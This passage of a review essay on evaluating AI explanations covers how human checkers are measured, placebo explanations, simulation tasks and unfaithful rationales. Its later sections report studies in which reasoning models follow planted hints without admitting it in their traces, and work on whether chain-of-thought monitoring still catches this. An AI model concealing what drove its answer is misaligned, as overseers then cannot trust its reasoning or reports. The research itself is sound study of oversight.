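The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28. Reader A's d′ is 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53. A reader who flags readily has a negative c, and one who flags reluctantly has a positive c. Reader A is therefore slightly better than Reader B at telling bad rationales from good ones, but flags too many. With the best threshold in the balanced experiment, A would score about 78% and B about 75%.

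Whether reader A or B is more useful depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Among 1,000 rationales of which 50 are bad, A catches 45 and wrongly flags 380, while B catches 35 and wrongly flags 190. A catches ten more bad rationales but raises 190 more false alarms, so A is more useful only if a miss does more than 19 times as much harm as a false alarm. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the same theory to people checking AI-assisted work, gives a formula for the best threshold, which depends on the harm from each kind of mistake and the proportion of errors.

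The figures for 5% also assume that readers behave the same way when bad rationales are rare, but people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the hit rate fell from 58% to 40% when targets appeared in 10% of trials instead of 50%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that the change comes mainly from a stricter criterion rather than lower sensitivity. They also describe several tasks in which the effect appeared only when people learned whether their answers were right. Checking rules is a different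 task from visual search, but a hit rate measured with half of the outputs wrong could well overstate the hit rate in a workplace where errors are rare.

Time and average accuracy can also fail to show a change in the criterion, c. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. People who saw its recommendation took 29 seconds on average, and people who had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation took 48.5. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, so a timed test would favour the recommendation. But the recommendation also lowered c by 0.19 compared with having no AI, and by 0.34 when it came with an explanation, which means people accepted themes on less evidence. Unaided participants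 were very cautious, so this was not necessarily a change for the worse.

A study of checking should report hit and false-alarm rates separately, along with d′ (sensitivity), c (response bias), the share of bad cases, and the response times for good and bad cases. It should also estimate accuracy at the share of bad cases expected in use. Both alien studies scored accuracy as a single proportion, although Lage and colleagues mention that the false-positive rate might matter in a real application.

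These estimates are hard to make from short experiments. A participant in the 2018 experiment saw only five or six wrong outputs, and catching all six gives a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. A common correction adds half a hit and one case, giving 6.5 out of 7, or 93%, but estimates from so few questions are still rough. Premise 2 is best supported when the same readers, using the same layout, are faster with one rationale and make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

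### Placebo explanations

Participants may also score well without using the rationale. To test for this, Dinu and colleagues gave some people a "placebo explanation" containing no information.

The 796 participants compared pairs of models that predicted Airbnb listing prices, and chose the one they expected to be more accurate on new listings. For each model, they saw a prediction for one listing, the error in that prediction, and a bar chart of the features that supposedly mattered most. In the placebo condition, the importance of each feature was random. The other charts came from ridge and lasso regression, which are two simple types of model, and from SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction.

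People with the placebo chose correctly 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They scored 49.5% with a smaller set of features and 60.2% with a larger set that included several yes-or-no features. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people chose the model with the smaller displayed error, although the instructions warned against this. That shortcut would have given the right answer in five of the ten smaller-set examples and six of the ten larger-set ones, close to the observed scores.

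The placebo gives a better baseline than chance. With the larger set of features, people who saw the SHAP charts scored 69.5%, almost 20 points better than guessing but only 9 points better than the placebo group, who saw random charts. The shortcut might therefore explain about half of the apparent benefit. People who saw the ridge charts scored 46.7%, well below the placebo group. If the genuine charts beat the placebo on the same examples, the rest of the screen cannot explain the whole difference. The comparison does not show that people understood the charts or that the charts described the models correctly.

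A consistency check needs a different control, because the rationale determines the right answer. People can check an output against random rules just as they can against real ones. The nearest equivalent would hide the rules and show only the input and output. Participants should then score about 50%, and a higher score would mean that they could work out some answers from the questions alone. The alien subject matter and the even split of right and wrong outputs already reduced this risk.

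### Asking which solution is easier to understand

Some current research still measures interpretability mainly by asking people. In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) cite the 2018 finding that complexity slows checking, but their main measure was preference. They studied a packing problem in which a computer assigns items to bins of limited capacity to pack as much as possible. The 73 participants compared pairs of equally good assignments and chose the one in each pair that they found easier to understand.

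People preferred solutions close to what a simple rule would produce (fill the largest bin first, starting with the largest items), bins with simple contents, and displays sorted by size. A difference of one standard deviation in each property lowered the odds of choosing the more complex solution by 27%, 21% and 31% respectively.

Other measures gave less support. People chose about 4% faster for each standard deviation by which the solutions differed in their closeness to the simple rule, but the other two properties had no reliable effect on speed. Webcam tracking showed no link between any of the properties and where people looked. The response times are also hard to compare with those for the aliens, because a quick choice between two solutions may show that the difference was obvious rather than that either solution was easy to use.

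Pegler and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate interpretability from superficial preference. They think the effect of the simple rule counts against a purely superficial explanation, because it does not depend on how the solution is drawn. The effect of visual order does depend on the drawing, since sorting the bins and items changes the picture but not the solution. For future studies, they recommend measuring people's accuracy and time on tasks such as verifying constraints, detecting errors or completing a partial solution. Such tasks could show whether sorting the bins helps people notice an overfilled one or only makes the solution look tidier.

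## Checking an output compared with predicting one

Premise 3 is that a rationale that is easy to check is also easy to use in other ways. Experimenters can test two other uses with the same rules: predicting an output from the input and the rationale (forward simulation), and answering a counterfactual question about a change to the input. If ease of checking does not carry over even to these tasks, it is unlikely to carry over to finding a model's mistakes or deciding when to trust it.

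### Three questions about one lunch

The alien's rules need one more line to make a counterfactual question interesting:

- coughing or checking the news means windy
- weekend and windy means fruit and grains
- weekend and laughing means vegetables and dairy

In a consistency check, the person sees "weekend, coughing" and a meal of an apple and bread, and answers yes or no. In forward simulation, the person isn't shown a meal and has to work out that the rules require fruit and grains, then choose foods that fit, such as grapes and rice. Someone checking could start from the apple and bread, find the rule that leads to fruit and grains, and check only whether its conditions hold, while someone predicting has to start from the input.

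A counterfactual question keeps the meal and changes one fact. If "coughing" becomes "checking the news", it is still windy, the apple and bread still fit, and the verdict stays the same. If "coughing" becomes "laughing", there is no wind, the third rule applies, and the meal no longer fits. The person has to judge the meal twice and compare the verdicts. This is harder when the original meal was wrong. An apple and cheese would suit neither the coughing alien nor the laughing one, so the right answer is "no change", even though different foods now fit the rules.

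All three questions have practical uses. Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score from a model. The lawyer may want to recalculate the score to check it, and to argue about how much it would change if one fact about the client were different. Lage and colleagues mention a user who wants to know whether a person of another race or gender would have received the same prediction.

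### The same people on three tasks

In the 2019 alien experiments, each participant did all three tasks. The table compares checking and counterfactual questions with simulation. Bold marks the differences that remain significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Experiment | Checking, extra seconds | Counterfactual, extra seconds | Checking, accuracy | Counterfactual, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
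| Size, meals | 4.1 | **13.7** | +0.48 | **−1.70** |
| Size, medicines | **10.5** | **21.0** | **+0.93** | **−1.41** |
| Concepts, meals | **15.4** | **19.9** | +0.53 | **−0.77** |
| Concepts, medicines | **16.3** | 8.6 | +0.65 | −0.37 |
| Repetition, meals | **13.7** | **16.6** | +0.20 | **−0.67** |
| Repetition, medicines | 13.0 | **20.3** | +0.15 | **−1.07** |

The accuracy weights are changes in log-odds. For example, if people got 90% of simulation questions right, a weight of +0.93 would mean they got about 96% of checking questions right, and a weight of −1.70 would mean they got about 62% of counterfactual questions right.

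Checking took people 4 to 16 seconds longer than simulation. They were somewhat more accurate at checking in all six experiments, but only one of the six differences remained significant after correction. People were least accurate on counterfactual questions in every experiment, and usually slowest on them too.

Lucky guesses may fully explain why people were more accurate at checking than at simulation. A consistency check has only two possible answers, while a simulation question has many more. Lage and colleagues accepted any combination of food categories that the rules allowed, but most combinations were wrong. Suppose a meal combines two of six categories and only one of the 15 pairs is right. Someone who can work out 80% of the answers and guesses the rest would score about 90% on checks and 81% on simulation. In the table's units, that gap is about 0.7, which is larger than the gap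 in five of the six experiments. Guessing does not explain why people did worse on counterfactual questions than on checks, because both had two possible answers.

People took longer to check a meal than to come up with one. Lage and colleagues suggest that people doing the other two tasks first worked out what the rules recommended, as in the simulation task, and then made the comparison. The comparison takes time because the person has to look up both foods and match them to the rule. Working backwards from the meal would have saved little effort, because the experimenters had made each recommended food match half of the lines in the rule set.

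If Lage and colleagues are right, the consistency check in these experiments included a prediction, so anyone who could do the check could also have made the prediction. That supports premise 3, but only for rationales like the ones in these experiments. In Fok and Weld's maze example, someone who has traced the path out of one maze may have no idea which path the system would draw through the next. Checking is much easier than predicting in that case, and success at one is little evidence of success at the other.

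Lage and colleagues also report that the kinds of complexity had similar effects on response time in all three tasks, so a rationale that was slow to check was generally slow to use for prediction. The statistical support for this is weaker than it looks, because the pooled regressions assumed that the effects were the same across tasks and could not test whether they were. The evidence for similar effects is the plotted averages for each task, which show similar trends.

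A larger limitation is that the experiment did not test transfer, since the rules stayed in view and each question concerned a new alien. A test of transfer would give someone the rules for one alien, let them check twenty meals, then take the rules away and ask what the alien would eat on a windy Saturday. This would show whether the person had learned anything from checking that they could still use without the rules. Lage and colleagues also compared average scores on each task but did not examine whether the people who were good at checking were also good at predicting.

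The conference version of the study treats the tasks as even more alike, describing all three as tests of simulatability, meaning a person's ability to step through a model's calculations and reach the same output. Lage and colleagues conclude that future experiments could use the simulation task alone and get the same results at lower cost. That is sensible if the aim is to measure simulatability. Their conclusion also implies that the researchers who did most to develop the timed consistency check did not think it measured anything that a prediction task would not.

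### Prediction and counterfactuals with trained models

The results of Slack and colleagues, who used small trained models, also suggest that success on one task carries over to another. Their participants simulated each model and then answered a counterfactual question about it. Random guessing would be right half the time on either task. The analysis covered the 930 people who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried their best.

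| Model | Simulation correct | Counterfactual correct | Counterfactual correct, among those who simulated correctly | Counterfactual correct, among those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 83% | 59% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 72% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 61% | 43% |

The three models rank in the same order on both tasks, although the difference between logistic regression and neural networks on simulation was not significant. The last two columns, calculated from the published counts, compare people who simulated a model correctly with those who did not. For every kind of model, those who simulated it correctly did better on the counterfactual question, by 17 to 26 percentage points. Part of that gap probably reflects care or skill with numbers, which would help on any task.

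The neural networks are an exception to the general agreement. People simulated them better than chance, but their score on the counterfactual question was not distinguishable from guessing after correction for multiple tests. The format of the two tasks may explain the difference. For the simulation, people followed a worksheet through each multiplication and addition, which sometimes took more than half an hour. For the counterfactual question, they could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. A person can complete such a worksheet correctly without noticing which inputs matter to the result. Long consistency checks could have the same weakness, since a reader can confirm each step without understanding the whole.

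### An easy formula and a bad price

The tasks so far are all intrinsic, and extrinsic uses, which also require knowledge of the world, are a harder test of premise 3. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a linear formula that, in its simplest version, added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed amount. Some participants saw this formula, some saw a longer one with eight features, and others saw only how many features the model used and what price it predicted. The model predicted the same price in every group for all but one apartment.

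In the first experiment, people guessed what price the model would predict for an apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best, as the researchers had expected. However, they followed the predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. The model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments, so following it more closely would have improved their estimates.

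The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $1.05 million for the bathrooms alone, which makes the predicted price far too high. People with any version of the model gave higher estimates than people without a model. Those who could see a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not, so seeing how the model worked made them worse at correcting its mistake. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

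A consistency check would not have caught this mistake, because the price follows from the formula. Someone could multiply out the bathrooms and the floor area, confirm the total, and never ask whether a third bathroom is worth $350,000 in a one-bedroom apartment. Answering that question requires knowledge of apartments, and doing the arithmetic may distract from it.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes. The numbers in the formula may have distracted people from the odd layout, and guessing the model's price accurately may have anchored their own estimates too high. In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates for every apartment before they heard about the model, and seeing the formula no longer affected how well they corrected the model's mistakes. In the fourth experiment, people did not have to guess the model's price. Those who saw the formula did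 worse again, but the difference essentially disappeared when a message in red warned them that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual.

In a pilot for the third experiment, people first estimated the price of each new apartment without seeing the model, then saw the model and its prediction. Those who had seen the two-feature formula with earlier apartments gave first estimates closer to the model's, so they had apparently learned the formula and were applying it from memory. The alien studies could not have shown this kind of transfer. The result is good evidence that people can learn a simple rationale by using it, but they will also learn its errors, and this formula overprices bathrooms.

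### When nobody has to read the explanation

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared predicting a system's decision with making the decision oneself. Participants saw photographs of meals and a simulated AI system that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The system was wrong a quarter of the time. Its explanations showed either four photographs of meals it classed as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

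In one experiment, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted what the system would decide. They were right 64% of the time, whether the explanations were example photographs or ingredient lists. Most preferred the photographs and trusted the system more when it used them. In the other experiment, a different group saw the system's recommendation and judged the fat content for themselves. When the recommendation was wrong, people with photographs gave the right answer 63% of the time, compared with 48% for people with ingredient lists. Yet most of them preferred the ingredient lists and trusted those more.

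A researcher who had run only the prediction task would have found the explanations equally useful and chosen the photographs because people liked them. That would have been the better choice, but only by luck, because the prediction scores did not show the difference. The difference is uncertain because it comes from 65 people who each saw about three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation, although Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

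Their explanation is that the prediction task forces people to study the system's reasons, because they cannot answer otherwise. People making their own decision can skip the reasons and accept the recommendation, and are more likely to when the reasons take effort to work through. In a small follow-up that fits this account, eleven people did the decision task while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the photographs, as people had in the prediction task. Talking about each explanation may have made them read it.

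The same objection applies to consistency checks, because people have to read the rationale to do them. A short checking time shows how quickly people can use a rationale when they have to, but not whether a busy doctor would read it at all. A consistency check can also miss errors in the rationale itself. For one of the meals, the system mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon. Those foods support its verdict of "high in fat", so a person has to compare the list with the plate to notice the error.

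### Predicting an output and stating the rule

People might also predict a model correctly without knowing what it does. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 people and a simulated classifier of wavy lines. Each line contained a short stretch with either an added peak (Class A) or an added valley (Class B). The rest of the line was random and had its own peaks and valleys, so the deciding stretch was hard to pick out by eye. A coloured overlay marked the part the classifier had supposedly used. It did not show whether to look for a peak or a valley, so participants had to learn that from 20 practice lines with feedback. They then predicted the class of 20 more lines without feedback.

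The experimenters varied how much of the coloured region covered the stretch that decided the class. They call this overlap "correctness", and it corresponds to how faithful the explanation is. Each participant saw only one level of correctness. At the end, participants described the pattern they thought the classifier used.

| Correctness of the overlay | Average accuracy of predictions | People who stated the rule |
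|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower when the overlay was 70% or 55% correct than when it was fully correct. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with a plausible range from a slight gain to a 15-point loss. With the fully correct overlay, 23 people got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many of the others did little better than guessing. Nobody scored above 75% with the 70% or 55% overlays.

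Among the 14 people who stated the rule at 100% correctness, 12 predicted at least 16 of the 20 lines correctly. At 85% correctness, only 8 of the 17 who stated the rule did so. Knowing the rule may have helped less at 85% because the overlay was partly in the wrong place and could have led people to look at the wrong peak. Baer and colleagues also note that a brief mention of "peaks" counted as stating the rule, which may have overstated what some people knew.

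Predicting well without stating the correct rule was also common. Of the 23 good predictors at 100% correctness, 12 stated the rule, 9 described a wrong one, and 2 reported no pattern. Some may have known the rule but struggled to put it into words, since a bump in an unlabelled line is hard to describe. Others may have learned to associate certain shapes under the coloured region with a class without forming a rule. Baer and colleagues treat prediction as one ability that counts as evidence of understanding, but not as the whole of understanding.

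These overlays also show a limit of the consistency check. Nobody can tell from a line and a coloured region alone whether "Class A" follows, because the region only marks where to look. The check works for rules and formulas because they determine an output. Many common explanations, including highlighted words and image regions, do not. Forward simulation applies more widely, because people can still be tested on whether such explanations help them predict the output.

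### Prediction with and without the rationale

Everyone in the study by Baer and colleagues saw an overlay, so the results show how the overlays compare with one another but not whether any of them helped. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, define a measure that includes the missing comparison:

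explanation utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

P stands for probability, and the predictions are about inputs that people have not seen. An experimenter can estimate both terms by giving two groups the same questions and showing the explanation to only one group.

The 55% overlay shows why the second term matters. People who saw it were right 52.5% of the time, which is close to guessing. If people without an overlay scored 50%, its utility would be a nearly worthless 2.5 percentage points. If they scored 58% by using the lines alone, its utility would be −5.5 points, and the overlay would be distracting people from evidence they could have used.

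A baseline can also expose a rationale that has nothing to do with the model. One example is the model that gives every alien an apple and bread. Someone who has seen ten of its meals but no rules will predict the eleventh correctly, while someone who has also read the rules about wind may wrongly predict vegetables and dairy for a laughing alien. In that case the rules have negative utility, however easy they are to check. Both groups must see the same past meals, so that only the rationale differs.

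The subtraction is much less informative for a consistency check, because people can score well with rules that no model uses. The simulation task in the alien experiments has the same problem, because a prediction counted as correct if it matched what the rules implied. Explanation utility measures people's knowledge of a model only when the model's actual outputs determine which answers are correct.

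Barez and colleagues propose the same subtraction for repairs. They take the chance that a person fixes a model's error with the explanation and subtract the chance without it. They warn that studies with people are expensive, and that an explanation that is clear to a specialist in neural networks may be opaque to a doctor. The experiments on meals also measured people's decisions without an explanation. People were right 68% of the time with the system's recommendation alone and 74% when an explanation was added, a gain of six points. But that average combines results for photographs and ingredient lists, which differed by 15 points when the system was wrong. To learn whether explanations help people catch mistakes, an experimenter would need to calculate the gain separately for right and wrong outputs.

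## Rationales that pass a check but do not describe the model

Premise 4 is that using a rationale well amounts to understanding the model. That can only be true if the rationale describes the model accurately, but an inaccurate rationale can pass every consistency check.

### A weekend without coughing

For the alien who is coughing at the weekend, the rationale has the same two rules as before: coughing or checking the news means windy, and weekend and windy means fruit and grains. If the model actually ignores coughing and recommends an apple and bread every weekend, someone who checks the meal against the rules will still correctly accept it, because the meal follows from them.

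More checks may not help. If the next alien is checking the news at the weekend, the rules imply fruit and grains, the model recommends an apple and bread, and the check passes again. The difference appears only on an input where the rules and the model disagree, such as a weekend when the alien is neither coughing nor checking the news. The rules then give no reason for fruit and grains, but the model still recommends an apple and bread.

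The problem is general. The right verdict in a consistency check depends on an input *x*, a rationale *r* and an output *y*:

verdict = C(*x*, *r*, *y*)

Faithfulness also depends on the model, which does not appear in this formula. Suppose one model runs the two rules and another ignores coughing, but both show the same rules and the same meal for the coughing alien. The rationale is faithful only to the first model. The person checking sees the same screen in both cases and should reach the same verdict in the same time.

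A failed check is more informative than a passed one. If the rules imply vegetables and the model returned an apple, it cannot have reached that output by following the rules alone. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar test, in which an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's. Such tests only work when a model produced the outputs, which was not the case in the alien experiments. They also work poorly when a system writes a new rationale for each output, because it can make each rationale fit its output.

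With language models, it sometimes takes a second input to show that a rationale does not describe the model. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) reports that models asked "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" sometimes answered yes to both, with a coherent-looking argument each time. A person who read only one of the arguments might find nothing wrong with it.

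In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases systematically by editing prompts and rerunning the model. When they asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a short random-number function, it misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Gemma had typically worked through the arithmetic correctly and then given a range that contradicted it, so a careful reader could have caught the mistake but could not have learned from the response that the parameter names caused it.

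Asking the model for its reasons did not help either. Karvonen and colleagues gave other models a transcript and asked them to predict whether a particular edit would change the original model's behaviour. Their predictions were no better when they also saw that model's explanation of why it had behaved as it did. The explanations therefore had no value by the previous section's measure of explanation utility.

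### Convincing and useful, but unfaithful

In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, a rationale that convinces people without describing the model is plausible but unfaithful. The consistency check measures neither plausibility nor faithfulness, since people can check whether a meal fits the rule that coughing means wind without believing the rule. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that a rationale can also be plausible when the output is wrong.

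Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with reasons the judge believes are the model's own. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful rationale may be the worst case here, because the reasons have legal consequences. A defence lawyer might spend the hearing disputing a factor the model never used, while nobody mentions the factor that raised the score.

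Even a rationale that improves people's decisions can be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of a text to explain a model's output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would trust the outputs with sensible-looking highlights, doubt the others, and make better decisions, even though the highlights would contain no information about how the model works.

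If a rationale helped people do better on extrinsic tasks, such as catching a model's mistakes, that would be a good reason to adopt it, but it would not show that the rationale is faithful.

### When the rules are the model

A good reply to the weekend meals example is that some rationales cannot go wrong in this way. An algorithm can learn a decision set from data, and a computer can then run those same rules to produce each recommendation, so the rules people read are the model itself. If this model recommended an apple and bread every weekend, its rule would be "weekend means apple and bread", and anyone reading it would see that coughing plays no part.

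The design of a learned decision set guarantees faithfulness, so the first half of premise 4 holds. The alien experiments used rationales in this form. A consistency check still does not test faithfulness, but a learned decision set does not require that test.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn against accepting a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" without testing it. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language models that assigns weights to the input words. Researchers had treated these weights as built-in explanations, but later work cast doubt on whether they were faithful. The claim is much easier to test for a decision set, because a developer can run the displayed rules on many inputs and check whether they always give the model's output.

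The guarantee covers only the part of the system that the rules describe. Suppose a neural network classifies a photograph of the alien's garden as windy or not windy, and a decision set then uses that label to choose the meal. People reading the rules would know that the label affects the meal, but not what the label is based on, which might be the colour of the sky.

#### Rules that approximate another model

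Often the rules are not the model. A developer might train a large neural network and then fit a short list of rules to its outputs. The usual measure of how well the rules match is *fidelity*:

fidelity = inputs on which the rules and the model agree / inputs tested

If 90 out of 100 aliens seen at weekends are coughing or checking the news, the rules about wind agree with the weekend model on those 90. The rules' fidelity is therefore 90%, even though the model ignores both coughing and news. If all 100 were coughing, fidelity would be 100%.

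High fidelity therefore shows that the rules predict the model's outputs on inputs like those tested. It is evidence about the model's reasoning only if two models with the same predictions reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg say that much of the research makes this assumption, and leave open whether it is true.

They also argue that an approximation loses information by definition, so it will always depart from the model's reasoning on some inputs. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given task or range of inputs, rather than ask whether it is faithful or not. The rules about wind predict the model's output well on windy weekends and badly on calm ones. A person who knows this can still use the rules, but a consistency check won't show on which weekends they are reliable.

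### Reasoning traces and planted hints

A reasoning trace, unlike a commentary written afterwards, can affect the answer. A language model produces text a small piece at a time, and everything it has written so far is part of the input for the next piece. But the trace is not a program that the computer runs. The computation that produces each piece happens inside the network, and the answer may depend very little on what the trace contains.

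Many researchers still treat traces as a form of interpretability. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found this in 16 of the 42 medical AI papers it surveyed and in 17 of the 27 papers on autonomous systems.

One way to test whether a trace leaves out a real influence is to plant one. *CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version of this hint test. The experimenters choose questions that the model answers correctly, and add a hint that suggests a wrong answer. They then keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, since the hint probably caused the switch, and count how often the trace admits it:

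score = switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint's influence / all switched answers

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind with six types of hint. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that models often disclosed the hint in under 20% of the cases where they used it.

Newer measurements are more mixed. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models. In 10,506 cases a model followed a misleading hint, and in only 11.8% of these did neither the trace nor the final answer text acknowledge it. But the answer text alone left it out more than half the time, so people who read only the answer would usually not know that the model had followed a hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in 93% of its traces and none of its answers,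 though these figures come from a rough keyword count. These results don't show that traces have become more honest since 2025, because the models and the scoring differ from those in the earlier tests.

The hint test may also be too strict. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that it mistakes incomplete traces for unfaithful ones. A short text cannot list everything that influenced a large network, so a trace might describe real steps and still omit the hint. They also used a second test, which removes the content of a reasoning step from the model's parameters and checks whether the answer changes. For two of the three small models they tested, generally at least half of the traces that failed the hint test, and that the second test could assess, passed the second test.

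Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. They take the increase as a sign that the traces are incomplete. A user normally sees only one trace, so the increase is less reassuring for them. Extra attempts made little difference when the hints were hidden in the question's formatting or metadata, which suggests that the models left these hints out for a reason other than lack of space.

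Whether a reader could detect the influence of an unmentioned hint depends on how the hint affects the reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes two possibilities. The hint might lead the model into plainly illogical reasoning, which a reader looking for errors could find. Or it might bias many small choices, such as which evidence to weigh more heavily. Each step could then look reasonable, and the answer could follow from the steps, without any sign of the hint.

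### When the model needs its trace

A more hopeful possibility is that models can hide their real reasons only on easy tasks. A model can copy a hinted answer without writing anything about the hint. If it has to do a long calculation to reach its answer, it may need the trace as working space, and the trace should then reveal more of what it is doing.

Emmons and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this in Google's Gemini models, and Dhoot's *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* repeated their experiment on 11 models from six families. All of the models followed simple hints without disclosing them. They did so 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they gave the hinted answer with no hint, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed the largest difference. When using a hint required computation, the models gave the hinted answer little more often than they would have without it. This is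 good evidence that models rarely use complicated hints in secret, but weaker evidence that they would disclose such hints if they used them, because they seldom used any.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a model's written steps affect its answer. They took reasoning traces that had led to correct answers, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. If the model relies on the altered step, its answer should go wrong. For Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, the answer went wrong in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a collection of hard reasoning tasks.

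These tests changed numbers in the school mathematics and wording elsewhere, so Jia and Mu also ran the missing combinations. Changing the wording led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of cases on school mathematics, while changing the numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases on harder arithmetic. The difficulty of the task therefore seems to matter much more than the type of alteration.

A model that gives the right answer after a step is altered may have ignored the step, or it may have detected and corrected the error. Gemma wrote such corrections in only 1.6% of cases on school mathematics, so there it seems mostly to have ignored the altered steps. A model trained specifically for reasoning was generally less likely to follow the altered steps, and for such models a low error rate could be a sign of careful reading. Jia and Mu also point out that their test shows whether the text constrains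 the answer, not whether it reflects the computation inside the network.

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) examined that computation more directly. The models had to follow chains of two to six invented facts and write down each intermediate result. The researchers left the text unchanged but replaced the model's internal activity at the point where it had written a result with the activity from a run with a different result. If the model used that step, its final answer should change to the one the substituted result implied.

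This happened for 77% of the steps in Qwen3-4B, close to the 83% that the researchers achieved by substituting the underlying fact. Editing the text gave 88%, so tests like Jia and Mu's may somewhat overstate how much the written steps matter. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the share was 55%, and it fell from 68% for chains of two facts to 30% for chains of six. Longer chains should increase the need for written steps, yet the weaker model relied on them less. The idea that traces become more faithful on harder tasks may therefore hold only for models that can cope with those tasks. Both models are small and the tasks are artificial, so it is uncertain how far the result extends.

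### Whether people can tell which steps matter

If a model does rely on its trace, people still have to work out which parts it relied on. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether they can. The traces came from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, on school mathematics problems that both solved correctly.

To find the true dependencies, the researchers deleted one sentence from a trace, kept the other earlier sentences, and had the model write a later target sentence again. They set the model to always choose its most likely continuation, so that random variation could not change the result. If the new sentence had a clearly different meaning from the original target, the target depended on the deleted sentence.

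Participants saw the problem and the trace up to the target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Only one of the four would change the target if deleted. Participants also saw the beginning of the sentence that the model wrote after this deletion. They had to pick the marked sentence responsible for the change, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

The 80 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, each answered 50 questions. On average they got 29% right, about two questions more than guessing would give. Scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People with a scientific or technical background did no better, and neither did those who spent longer on a question. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the popular choice was right only about 40% of the time.

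Scores were 38% for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen3-32B. Qwen's score is below chance, which suggests that the text led people towards the wrong sentences.

One question shows why the task is so hard. It asks how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader might well choose the earlier sentence that gives the length of the sprints. The correct choice is a remark about breaking the problem down step by step. Without that remark, the model would have begun its next sentence by considering what to find first.

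This example also suggests a limit to the result, because removing the remark changed what the model wrote next but probably would not have changed the answer of 540 metres. Participants may have been looking for the sentence that the target logically requires, but they were tested on which sentence affected the model's next words. Levy and colleagues would reply that this difference is their finding, because people read the text as an argument and the model does not use it as one. Their result is strong evidence that people cannot trace how one sentence leads to another in these models, but weaker evidence about whether people can identify the steps that decide the answer.

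### Measuring a step by its effect on the answer

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect on the answer. They define the importance of a step as its *advantage*, a term from reinforcement learning, where it means how much better an action is than what the learner would do on average. For a reasoning step, it is the change the step makes to the probability of the final answer:

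A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

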